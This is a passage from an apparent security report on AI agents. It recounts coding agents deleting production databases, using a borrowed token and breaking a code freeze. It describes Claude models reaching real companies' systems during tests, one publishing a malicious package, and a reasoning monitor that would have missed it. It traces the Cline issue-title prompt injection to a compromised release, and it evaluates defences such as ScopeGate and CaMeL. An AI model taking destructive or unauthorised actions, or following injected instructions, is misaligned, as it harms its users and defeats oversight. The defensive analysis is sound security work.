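An instruction also works only if the model correctly identifies when it applies. A rule against deleting production data won't protect a production database that the model misidentifies as a test one. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 made this mistake in July 2026, and that backups restored only part of the data. An access control avoids this problem because it checks the request's actual target.

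On 20 July, Lemkin said that nobody could enforce a freeze in apps like Replit, and the agent broke another one seconds later. He was right about the product he was using, but a host can enforce a freeze by revoking the agent's write access until the user logs in and restores it. SaaStr doubts that a planning-only mode enforces a freeze. It would if it removed the agent's tools and credentials, but not if it only added another instruction to the prompt.

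### The PocketOS deletion and other cases in 2026

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026 even though it had a separate test environment. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6. While working in the test environment, the agent found that a credential didn't match. It then took an access token from an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume contained the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

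PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that this option was not obvious when they created one.

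Even the narrower tokens might not have prevented the deletion. As Abdelwahab describes them, they limit where a token works but not what it can do there. PocketOS needed to manage the domains of a live service, so a token restricted to the production environment could probably still have deleted the production volume. A token that could only manage domains could not have deleted the volume.

Railway kept its ordinary backups on the same volume, so they seemed to have been deleted too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and the next morning people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings. Railway later recovered all the data.

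| Control | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials for development and production | Missing | Undermined by a production token the agent could read |
| No destructive permission by default | Missing | Missing |
| Backups outside the agent's reach | The rollback worked | Ordinary backups seemed lost, but Railway recovered the data |
| Second authorisation for irreversible acts | Missing, apart from written instructions | Missing from the interface the agent used |

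PocketOS also had written rules against destructive actions, which worked no better than Lemkin's. Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing".

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, though Cyera sells products meant to prevent this. Such reports need checking. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent erasing a finished season of a Swedish reality show. The broadcaster, TV4, denied this and had blamed human error, according to Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026). Either way, the backup system had failed, and the editors had to start again from the raw footage.

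A prompt can also describe a barrier that does not exist. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because its systems were reachable. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, but it also believes the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident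 because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

### The right permission at the wrong moment

Excessive autonomy can cause harm even when every permission is justified. Suppose a car-rental company lets an assistant cancel bookings because customers ask for this every day. The assistant reads that a depot will close for repairs next month, gets the date wrong and cancels forty bookings for this afternoon. It needed the permission, used the proper tool and sent valid requests. Limiting the permission to a single task would not have prevented the error if that task was to deal with the closure.

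Of the three root causes, this one least resembles an old permission flaw. Conventional booking software may also have permission to cancel any booking, but a programmer decided in advance when it would do so, such as when a customer presses a button. The same was true of Hardy's compiler. With an agent, the model's output determines when the agent uses its permissions. The closest precedent is an employee with the authority to make a serious mistake, a risk companies have long managed with second signatures and spending limits.

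### Asking a person first

OWASP's remedy for excessive autonomy is human approval, which a developer can build into the tool or into the system that receives the request. The receiving system is the safer place for it. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours, but its API, which PocketOS's agent used, carried them out at once.

Approval should also require something the agent does not have. To restore a backup, Replit makes the user type the word "restore". This prevents accidental restores, but an agent that controls a browser could type the word too. Crane suggests sending the confirmation by text message or email. That works only if the agent cannot read the messages, so email would be a poor choice for an assistant that manages the user's inbox.

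Even a secure approval step depends on the person paying attention. Lemkin had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. Over 100 hours of work, this could have produced a very large number of requests, nearly all harmless. Suppose a user receives 50 requests a day and one in 500 is harmful. A harmful request then arrives about once every ten days, and a user who approves everything unread makes the right decision 99.8% of the time. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests under these conditions.

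A careful person supervising a reliable agent would approve almost everything, so a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. A better measure is the share of harmful requests that people reject. Because real harmful requests are rare, a company may have to insert realistic but harmless test requests to measure this.

As with outgoing email, the approval screen should not rely on the model's summary. If the agent describes a deletion as clearing test data, the user may approve it for the same reason Anthropic's monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

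### Undo, delay and limits

Undoing a change does not require anyone to recognise the mistake in advance, but the undo feature has to cover the kind of damage that occurred. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days, which does not help a user whose database still exists but has lost its rows. That user needs a backup or a restore to an earlier point in time. Replit's ordinary rollback leaves databases unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and even then it never restores the production database. Restoring a backup can also lose data that customers entered after it was made.

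Delaying a deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. That would have been long enough for PocketOS, which contacted Railway within ten minutes. But the agent deleted the database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have expired if nobody had looked until Monday. Less obvious damage, such as a few wrong prices, could go unnoticed for much longer.

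Limits restrict how much an agent can do before someone intervenes. OWASP lists rate limits among the measures that reduce damage but do not prevent it. A limit of five cancellations an hour would have saved most of the forty bookings in the car-rental example, but not PocketOS's database, which a single request deleted. Spending limits work the same way and don't require judging whether each purchase is sensible. In three and a half days, small charges on Replit added up to $607.70 beyond Lemkin's $25 monthly subscription. He didn't object at the time, but with a limit, he would have had to decide whether to continue.

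None of these measures can undo the sending of an email or the disclosure of a secret. Approval is most useful for irreversible actions like these. If developers make the agent's other actions reversible and limit their scale, the user may have only two or three requests a day to approve, and enough time to read them.

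## Cline's issue-handling agent and the compromised release

In December 2025 Cline, which makes an open-source coding assistant, set up an agent to sort and answer issues in its GitHub repository. Issues are bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post, and the agent acted on them without human approval. On 17 February 2026 an outsider released an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, probably after stealing a password-like token through the agent.

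### From a public issue to a published package

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) describes the same attack route as *Clinejection* (2026), by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw. The agent ran in a workflow, an automated job that GitHub runs for a project. An attacker had to cross five boundaries.

1. *From the public to the prompt*: any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the workflow copied the issue's title into the model's prompt.
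2. *From the prompt to a machine*: the agent had a shell tool, so a model that followed instructions in the title could run commands on the machine hosting the workflow. When Khan tested this on a copy of the project, the model complied every time.
3. *From issues to releases*: the issue workflow shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test version. An attacker could plant files in the cache, and the nightly workflow would later run them.
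4. *From the nightly workflow to its credentials*: the nightly workflow held publishing tokens, and these could also publish the main version.
5. *From the credentials to users*: npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript programs, accepted a new version from anyone who held a valid token.

The flaw certainly existed, but the evidence that the outsider used it is circumstantial. Khan noticed suspicious failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, and thought the issue agent was the most obvious way in. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, then searched public archives of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January with instructions for the agent in its title. An unknown user had apparently copied the instructions from Khan's test project, which was public at the time. The outsider therefore very likely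 got in through the issue agent, though the theft of the token remains an inference.

### Eight hours and 4,000 downloads

Khan had reported the flaw on 1 January and tried to reach Cline three more times before publishing it on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The npm page that staff used to check their work did not list the exposed token and showed no active ones. On 10 February someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything. Six days later the outsider used the exposed npm token.

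According to the official advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the unauthorised version appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the unauthorised one as deprecated seven minutes later. The only change to the package was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent program. Cline's code editor extensions were unaffected.

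*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, a report by the security company StepSecurity (Likhith, 2026), gives the figure of about 4,000 downloads. The number of victims may be lower, since one build server may download the same package many times. Another security company, Socket, estimated that Cline usually gets around 90,000 downloads a week, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. That is about 4,300 in eight hours, so the compromised version was downloaded at about the normal rate. Some of those downloads did install OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in installations that day.

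The advisory rates the incident's severity as low, which Bargury disputes. The rating is reasonable for what the package did, although Likhith points out that OpenClaw can run commands and keeps running after a user removes Cline. But the rating understates the seriousness of the flaw, because an attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware.

### Two confused deputies

The attack needed two programs to misuse Cline's authority, and only one of them contained a language model.

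| Program | Source of the instruction | Authority it used | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue agent | A stranger's issue title | Cline's permission to run commands and write to the cache | Whether the stranger was entitled to do either |
| Nightly workflow | Files in the cache | Cline's access to its publishing tokens | Who had put the files there |

The nightly workflow was a conventional confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It ran the planted files with its own privileges because it treated everything in the project's cache as Cline's. The outsider didn't need a deputy for the last step and could present the publishing token to npm directly, because such a token works for anyone who holds it.

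### What the list of permissions left out

On paper, the issue workflow had modest permissions. It could read Cline's public code and write to issues. Khan found that the only secret directly exposed to it was the key for Anthropic's model. A reviewer might have worried about the shell tool, but none of the listed permissions covered publishing software.

GitHub's caching rules gave the workflow more influence than the list suggested. Any workflow running on a project's main branch has ambient authority to use that branch's cache, even if its developer never set up caching. The resulting path looks like this, where each arrow means that one item can affect the next:

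issue title → agent → cache → nightly workflow → publishing token → npm package → users' computers

To find out what an agent can affect, a developer has to list everything the agent can write to, then every program that reads what the agent writes, then everything those programs can write to. A list of the agent's direct permissions is not enough, as Miller pointed out in defending capabilities.

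Several older security measures would have stopped the attack, whatever the model wrote. Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands. He also advised Cline not to use caches in workflows with release credentials, and to publish nightly versions under a separate package name and account. Separating the nightly versions matters because npm ties a token to a package, and Cline used one package for both its nightly and main versions.

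Cline required a maintainer to approve production releases, but only its own workflow enforced this, so anyone with the npm token could publish without approval. Likhith reports that Cline's earlier releases had used trusted publishing, in which npm checks that a release comes from an approved workflow. But npm still accepted releases made with the old kind of token, without this check. Turning off such tokens would have blocked the release on 17 February. It might not have stopped an attacker who was still running code inside the nightly workflow, if that workflow was also approved to publish, so Cline was right to remove the cache as well.

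### How common the pattern is

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for similar flaws in 13,392 GitHub workflows that used AI components. Their software traced whether text that outsiders can write, such as issues and comments, could reach an agent's prompt and then influence something important. It flagged 519 possible flaws, of which the researchers judged 496 exploitable. They reported 187 of the previously unknown cases and received 26 replies. Maintainers accepted or fixed 24, so most of the 496 rest on the researchers' own judgement.

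The study covers both of OWASP's categories. Some workflows, including Cline's, had excessive agency because a stranger's text could steer the agent's own tools. Others had insecure output handling because a later script used the agent's output without enough checking. In OpenAI's project for its coding agent, Codex, for example, a model chose labels for an issue, and a script applied whatever labels the model returned. A fixed list of permitted labels would limit the damage.

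Only 21 of the 1,033 reusable components that Wang and colleagues examined let a developer restrict who could trigger them, though this is less worrying because 301 of the components did not use a language model. Cline's component had such a setting, but Cline had opened it to everyone because its agent had to accept bug reports from the public.

### Offering a tool and authorising a call

A developer could have protected Cline by not giving the agent a shell. This is a decision about tool exposure, or which tools a model is offered. But some agents need a dangerous tool to do their job, so someone must also decide which uses of it to allow. Per-call authorisation means making this decision for each request, based on its arguments and the user it serves.

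Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited whether three popular toolkits do this by default. The title's "capability gates" are controls on tool exposure, unrelated to Hardy's capabilities. The audit examined fixed versions of the toolkits' public source code, tracing what happens between a model's request and the tool's execution.

| Toolkit | Controls present by default | Treatment of the values a model supplies |
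|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | A list of tools and, usually, a check on argument types | Passed to the tool without an authorisation check |
| LlamaIndex | A list of tools and a description of their arguments | Passed to the tool without an authorisation check |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A list of permitted actions and an access key with limited scope | Amounts, customers and payment references sent on to Stripe |

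The stakes are highest for Stripe's toolkit because Stripe processes payments. Its restricted key can prevent an agent from issuing any refunds, but if the agent's job includes refunds, the toolkit does not check whether a given customer should receive a given amount. The audit did not cover any further checks that Stripe's servers may make.

### The payout account

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with an assistant that can change the bank account into which a merchant receives payments. Suppose the model, misled by a message it has read, produces this request:

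```
update_payout_account(account = "acct_ATTACKER_999")
```

The value in that position was text, as the tool required, so the type check passed. LangChain then ran the tool and changed the account in a simulated payment system. Neither LangChain nor LlamaIndex checked whether anyone had approved that account.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools. In simplified form, it allows a payment request only if:

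tool ∈ *T*  and  account ∈ *A*  and  0 ≤ amount ≤ *L*

Here *T* is the set of permitted tools, *A* the set of approved accounts and *L* the spending limit. A request to change the payout account has no amount, so only the first two conditions apply. The merchant's approved set contains one account:

*A* = {acct_MERCHANT_001}

The request names a different account, so ScopeGate rejects it before the tool runs. For some actions, ScopeGate also requires a unique key for each operation, so an agent stuck in a loop cannot repeat a payment.

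An account number, like the file name in Hardy's story, doesn't itself grant permission, so the approved set has to. The set must come from the business's own records, never from model output. Otherwise, the message that corrupted the request could also add the attacker's account to the set.

An early version of ScopeGate's rule about amounts rejected any amount above the limit, but it let through NaN, a special value meaning "not a number". Every greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so the check did not reject it. The corrected version accepts an amount only if it is confirmed to be within the range, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

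### Test results and their limits

ScopeGate allowed none of 48 fixed test cases, which included misspelled tool names, disguised account numbers and invalid amounts. In a second test, a language model attacked it over 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised requests, and ScopeGate blocked them all. Nine other requests were malformed, and two were harmless and went through.

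These tests can find bugs, as they did with NaN, but they can't prove that none remain. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless requests, but ten are too few to show how often it would block legitimate requests in real work. If it wrongly blocked one in five, all ten would still get through about 11% of the time.

One independent researcher did the audit and developed the remedy, ScopeGate, and so had an interest in finding a gap it could fill. The payments were simulated, and the attack in the toolkit demonstration was a fixed request rather than a live model's response. These limitations cast little doubt on the central finding, because anyone can read the same source code and look for the missing check.

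Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Delegation Without Trust*. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none of the three toolkits confined a hijacked agent by default. Their employer, VotalAI, sells a product that does. LangGraph is the only toolkit in both studies, so their findings confirm the result for LangGraph and extend the pattern to the other two.

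A toolkit's developers could fairly reply that they can't know which bank accounts a merchant has approved. LangChain and LlamaIndex both let application developers add human approval, and any developer can write a check inside a tool. The lack of a default check is therefore not a vulnerability in itself, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that it is. But a toolkit could refuse to run a payment tool until someone supplies a rule for it. As with SQL injection, a safer default would protect applications whose developers never add the check.

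The case for a check outside the model is stronger for companies that use cheap models. In a separate benchmark by Mellafe Zuvic, 12 low-cost models attempted an unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. The benchmark used one author's test cases, and some flagships also did badly. With a gate in place, a company that switches to a cheaper model may see more blocked requests, but the approved accounts stay the same.

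### Where checking arguments stops working

ScopeGate would not have helped Cline's agent much as Cline had built it. A program can check an account number against a list, but a shell tool's argument is a whole command, and a short command can download and run a much longer program. Approving each command would require predicting everything it might do, including to a shared cache. Cline needed narrower tools before per-call authorisation could work. For example, a tool that adds a label to an issue takes an issue number and a label, which a program can easily check.

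Even with suitable tools, somebody has to maintain the rules. A merchant who changes banks must have the new account approved, and a company with hundreds of suppliers may need to update its list every week. Generating rules automatically would save work, but if a model writes them, an attacker may be able to influence the rules as well as the request. Even if the rules are correct, ScopeGate would allow a refund below the limit to an approved customer who is owed nothing.

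## CaMeL: an agent design built on capabilities

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is an agent design in which the model that plans the work never reads untrusted text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on a simpler idea that Simon Willison had published two years earlier.

### Two models and a controller

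*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides an assistant between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. A controller between them, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores the results.

Suppose Maya asks for a summary of her latest email. The controller fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`, but passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, which the controller gets from the quarantined model and stores as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then sends the controller a command to display `$VAR2`. An instruction hidden in the email may corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, which has the tools.

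Willison called this solution "pretty bad", partly because it would be complicated to build and any mistake could let untrusted text through to the privileged model. Debenedetti and colleagues found a further problem. In their example, a user asks the system to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's title. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an instruction planted in the notes could make it return the attacker's address. The document would then go to the attacker even though the privileged model's plan was correct.

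A program's control flow is the sequence of steps it runs, and its data flow determines which values those steps use. The two-model pattern protects the control flow but leaves the data flow open to attack. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepted this criticism and welcomed CaMeL.

### CaMeL's four parts

- *The privileged model* reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program that does the whole job. It writes in a restricted form of Python, a language that models know well.
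- *The quarantined model* extracts information from untrusted text. It has no tools, and the program can require its answer to take a particular form, such as an email address.
- *The interpreter* runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
- *The policies* are small Python functions. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the relevant policy, which examines the values and their tags and then allows or denies the call.

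Only the two models are unpredictable. The interpreter and the policies apply the same rules whatever text the models produce, as an output encoder does.

### Sending Bob his document

For the request about Bob, the privileged model might write a program like this:

```python
notes = find_latest_meeting_notes()
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes, EmailAddress)
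document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose Maya made the request, everyone at the meeting can edit the notes, and the document is a price list that only Maya and Bob may read. As the program runs, the interpreter builds up these tags:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The shared notes | Everyone at the meeting |
| `title` and `address` | The shared notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
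| `document` | The document store, and the notes that supplied the title | Maya and Bob |

The policy for `send_email` could be that the recipient must be one of the attachment's permitted readers:

recipient ∈ readers(document)

Bob is a permitted reader, so the email goes out. Someone who can edit the notes might try to interfere in several ways, with different results:

| What the attacker adds to the notes | What happens |
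|---|---|
| An instruction to delete Maya's files | Nothing, because the program has no deletion step and the quarantined model has no tools |
| The attacker's address in place of Bob's | The policy denies the email, because the attacker may not read the price list |
| The title of a salary file that Bob may not read | The policy denies the email |
| The title of last year's price list, which Bob may read | Bob receives the wrong prices |

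The last attack works because every step is permitted. The tags record where the title came from, but not whether it is correct. A stricter policy could reject any value that came from the notes, but it would also block the legitimate request, since Maya told the assistant to look there.

The program may also contain branches. If Maya asks the assistant to mark the email as urgent when the notes mention a deadline, an attacker can add a false deadline to them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The attacker can choose between steps the program already contains, but can't add new ones.

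People often send a document to someone because that person can't open it yet, and the reader policy would deny such an email even when no attacker is involved. CaMeL can then ask the user to approve it. Willison describes a similar rule, under which the assistant emails known addresses immediately and asks before emailing unfamiliar ones. Too many of these requests would lead to approval fatigue.

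### The AgentDojo results

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti had also helped to create. *AgentDojo* (2024) contains 97 tasks in a simulated workplace, bank, Slack workspace and travel service. To test security, it combines tasks with attackers' goals and hides the attacker's instruction in text that a tool returns. The benchmark began with 629 of these combinations. The version that Peters-Gill and colleagues used pairs every task with every attacker's goal in the same setting:

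(40 × 14) + (16 × 9) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) = 949

In its revised version of June 2025, the CaMeL paper reports that the agent completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, reproduce the detailed results for two of the models:

| Setting | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, o4-mini-high | Successful attacks |
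|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 0 of 144 | 62.5% | 1 of 144 |
| Workplace | 53.8% | 0 of 574 | 81.4% | 0 of 574 |
| Slack | 48.6% | 0 of 105 | 68.6% | 0 of 105 |
| Travel | 1.4% | 0 of 140 | 74.3% | 0 of 140 |

Only one attack in 1,926 succeeded, but zero successful attacks is weaker evidence of security when the agent also fails its ordinary tasks. With Gemini, CaMeL completed almost none of the travel tasks, and an agent that fails early may never reach the attacker's text. The gap between the two models also shows how much CaMeL depends on the model's ability to write a good program.

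CaMeL also requires more computation. With GPT-4o, the median task required 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as it did without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters because its programs are longer than ordinary tool requests. Using a smaller quarantined model could reduce the computation, since extracting an address is easier than writing a program. Willison points out that this model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer, which would also keep private documents away from the company that supplies the privileged model.

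### Reruns in 2026

Later tests have mostly confirmed CaMeL's security but found a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran the published code on the original benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when not under attack. The paper's rival design, SecureClaw, completed 59.

AgentDojo understates CaMeL's performance unless the format of each tool's results is added to the tool descriptions. CaMeL's privileged model writes the code that handles a tool's results before the tool has returned any, so it needs their format in advance. AgentDojo's descriptions leave this out because an ordinary agent can read the result and adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the formats to get reasonable performance from CaMeL, as its designers had done.

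Policies can also make an agent less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completed. Results obtained without policies therefore overstate how useful a fully protected agent would be.

CaMeL can still protect newer models against new attacks, although they resist many older ones without it. AgentDojo's attacks date from 2024. When Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark for teams of agents, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, while 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a recent model on a selection of AgentDojo's attacks, and none worked, with or without a defence. On newly written cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and 2.5% against CaMeL.

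The same study tested PromptArmor, a filter that checks untrusted text before the agent processes it. With PromptArmor, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks, whereas with CaMeL it completed 27.5%. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference in security may be only two attacks. Many companies would choose the filter on these figures. The argument for CaMeL is that an attacker may get past a filter by rewording an instruction, but can't use rewording to add a step to a program that the privileged model has already written. This matters most when a single successful attack would do serious harm.

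### Tasks that an agent can't plan in advance

CaMeL's main cost in usefulness comes from writing the program before reading the data. Costa and colleagues, who designed FIDES, give a precise account of which tasks this affects. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that would complete a task when the agent's data is *d*. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

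⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

Sending today's schedule to Maya's manager is data independent, because the assistant reads the calendar and sends an email whatever the calendar contains. Completing everything due today on a to-do list is data dependent, because the assistant has to read the list to determine which actions are needed. One item might require a phone call and another a payment.

A CaMeL program can handle some variation through branches and loops, but the privileged model has to account for every case when it writes the program. FIDES is more flexible because it can reveal hidden data to its planning model when a task requires it.

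Most of the failed tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined needed an action that became apparent only after a tool returned its result. In other cases, an agent that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones, and the program continued as if this were the data requested. The researchers also tested teams of agents on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Using CaMeL in every agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Better models write programs that cover more cases, but no model can plan for an instruction it is not allowed to read.

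The design is especially hard to apply to agents that operate a computer from screenshots, because they can rarely predict what the next screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it by having the privileged model write a complete plan with branches for different screens. A quarantined vision model describes each screenshot, and the program stops if a separate check detects an attack.

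CaMeL is one of several designs that trade flexibility for security. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six:

| Pattern | How it limits injected text |
|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text |
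| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the untrusted text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program first, as in CaMeL |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they recommend choosing a design pattern to suit a narrower job. A shop's chatbot that only directs customers to the right page could use an action selector, which is much simpler than CaMeL. CaMeL makes more sense for an office assistant that receives requests too varied for a fixed list of actions.

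### Are CaMeL's tags capabilities?

CaMeL's tags are more like information-flow labels than like Hardy's capabilities. A program cannot write to Tymshare's billing file without a capability for it, whereas a CaMeL tag grants no permission. The tag describes a value and has no effect unless a policy checks it. If a developer runs CaMeL without policies, as Peters-Gill and colleagues did, the tags block nothing, though an attacker still can't add steps to the program.

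The tags also combine the way FIDES labels do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the mechanism "capability-based information-flow tracking", which is a fair compromise.

Like capabilities, the tags can't be forged, because the interpreter stores them separately from any text the models write. But CaMeL's tools still rely on ambient authority. In the program for Bob, `fetch_document` receives a title from the notes and opens the document with Maya's permissions. Tymshare's compiler had the same weakness. In a capability system, the notes would contain a capability for the document instead of its title. Even without a written policy, someone editing the notes could then substitute only a document they could already open.

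Odersky and colleagues built TACIT, a system that uses capabilities in Hardy's sense. The agent writes its programs in Scala, a language whose compiler can work out which capabilities each piece of code might use. To open files in a folder, the code needs a capability for that folder, which is valid only within a marked block. If the code would keep the capability beyond that block, the compiler rejects the program before it runs.

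TACIT gives the agent secret text in a sealed container. The agent's code can process the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities, so those functions cannot print the text or send it anywhere. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret reached the agent's output. Without the containers, secrets leaked in two trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 with MiniMax M2.5.

Odersky and colleagues recorded one failure when they tested TACIT on AgentDojo. A user asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the correct hotel but quoted the reviews in its reply, which AgentDojo counted as a successful attack because the reply named the attacker's hotel. The rules allowed the agent to show reviews to the user, so neither capabilities nor labels would have prevented this.

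### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's separation of instructions from data can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents. One read a database of job applicants, another sent notifications, and an orchestrator instructed both. They planted an instruction in the database, then asked the orchestrator to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack.

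The orchestrator's program pasted the summary into a sentence telling the notification agent what to do. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction too. The model then wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Each agent followed its own program, but the text lost its "untrusted" tag when it passed between them. Second-order SQL injection works in much the same way.

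The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, resembles a parameterised query. One agent sends another an instruction and a separate set of values:

```python
message = "Send the summary to Julie on Slack."
variables = {"summary": summary}
```

The receiving agent's privileged model sees only the message, and the interpreter rejects any message that contains text derived from a tool's output. Averaged over five models, attacks in the adapted version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the change lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points. Multi-CaMeL works only when each agent takes instructions from a single superior. Agents that share a memory or exchange messages as equals would need a more elaborate design.

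Long conversations can cause a similar problem. Odersky and colleagues point out that a value loses its tags once it enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. If Maya asks a follow-up question and the privileged model can read the earlier replies, those replies may include an untagged summary of a stranger's email.

### Leaks that the tags miss

Sometimes a program reveals a secret without copying it. Consider these three lines:

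```python
large = "no"
if balance > 10000:
    large = "yes"
```

If the balance is high, the last line runs and CaMeL's interpreter tags `large` as secret. Otherwise the line does not run, and `large` keeps its public tag. Anyone who sees the value "no" still learns that the balance is 10,000 or less. Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL's tracking and trace it to examples from the 1970s.

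A second leak comes from the code that makes CaMeL retry after a failure. Whether a policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, so each failure may reveal one fact about that secret. A single fact is often harmless, but a program that can retry indefinitely could reveal the whole secret piece by piece.

An outside attacker would struggle to exploit either leak, because the privileged model writes the program without reading the attacker's text. The leaks matter more if the privileged model is untrustworthy, or if it unintentionally writes a program with a branch that causes one.

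LLMbda, a small programming language that Garby and colleagues designed for agents, comes with a computer-checked proof that it has no such leaks. Roughly, changing a secret cannot change what an outsider sees, or how likely they are to see it, except by stopping the program from finishing. An agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in AgentDojo's banking tests. In both failures, the agent's program had declared some untrusted data to be trusted. The proof guarantees that the interpreter follows the labels, but the language still lets a model write a program that changes them unwisely.

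### Who writes the policies

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection, partly because someone has to write the policies and maintain them. Willison is "deeply nervous" about any system that makes ordinary users think about security policies, and hopes for a version with good defaults.

CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types. If Maya pastes a stranger's email into her request, the privileged model reads it as part of her instructions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests screening requests before the privileged model sees them. That would help with careless pasting, but the screen has to recognise malicious text and, like any filter, can miss some of it.

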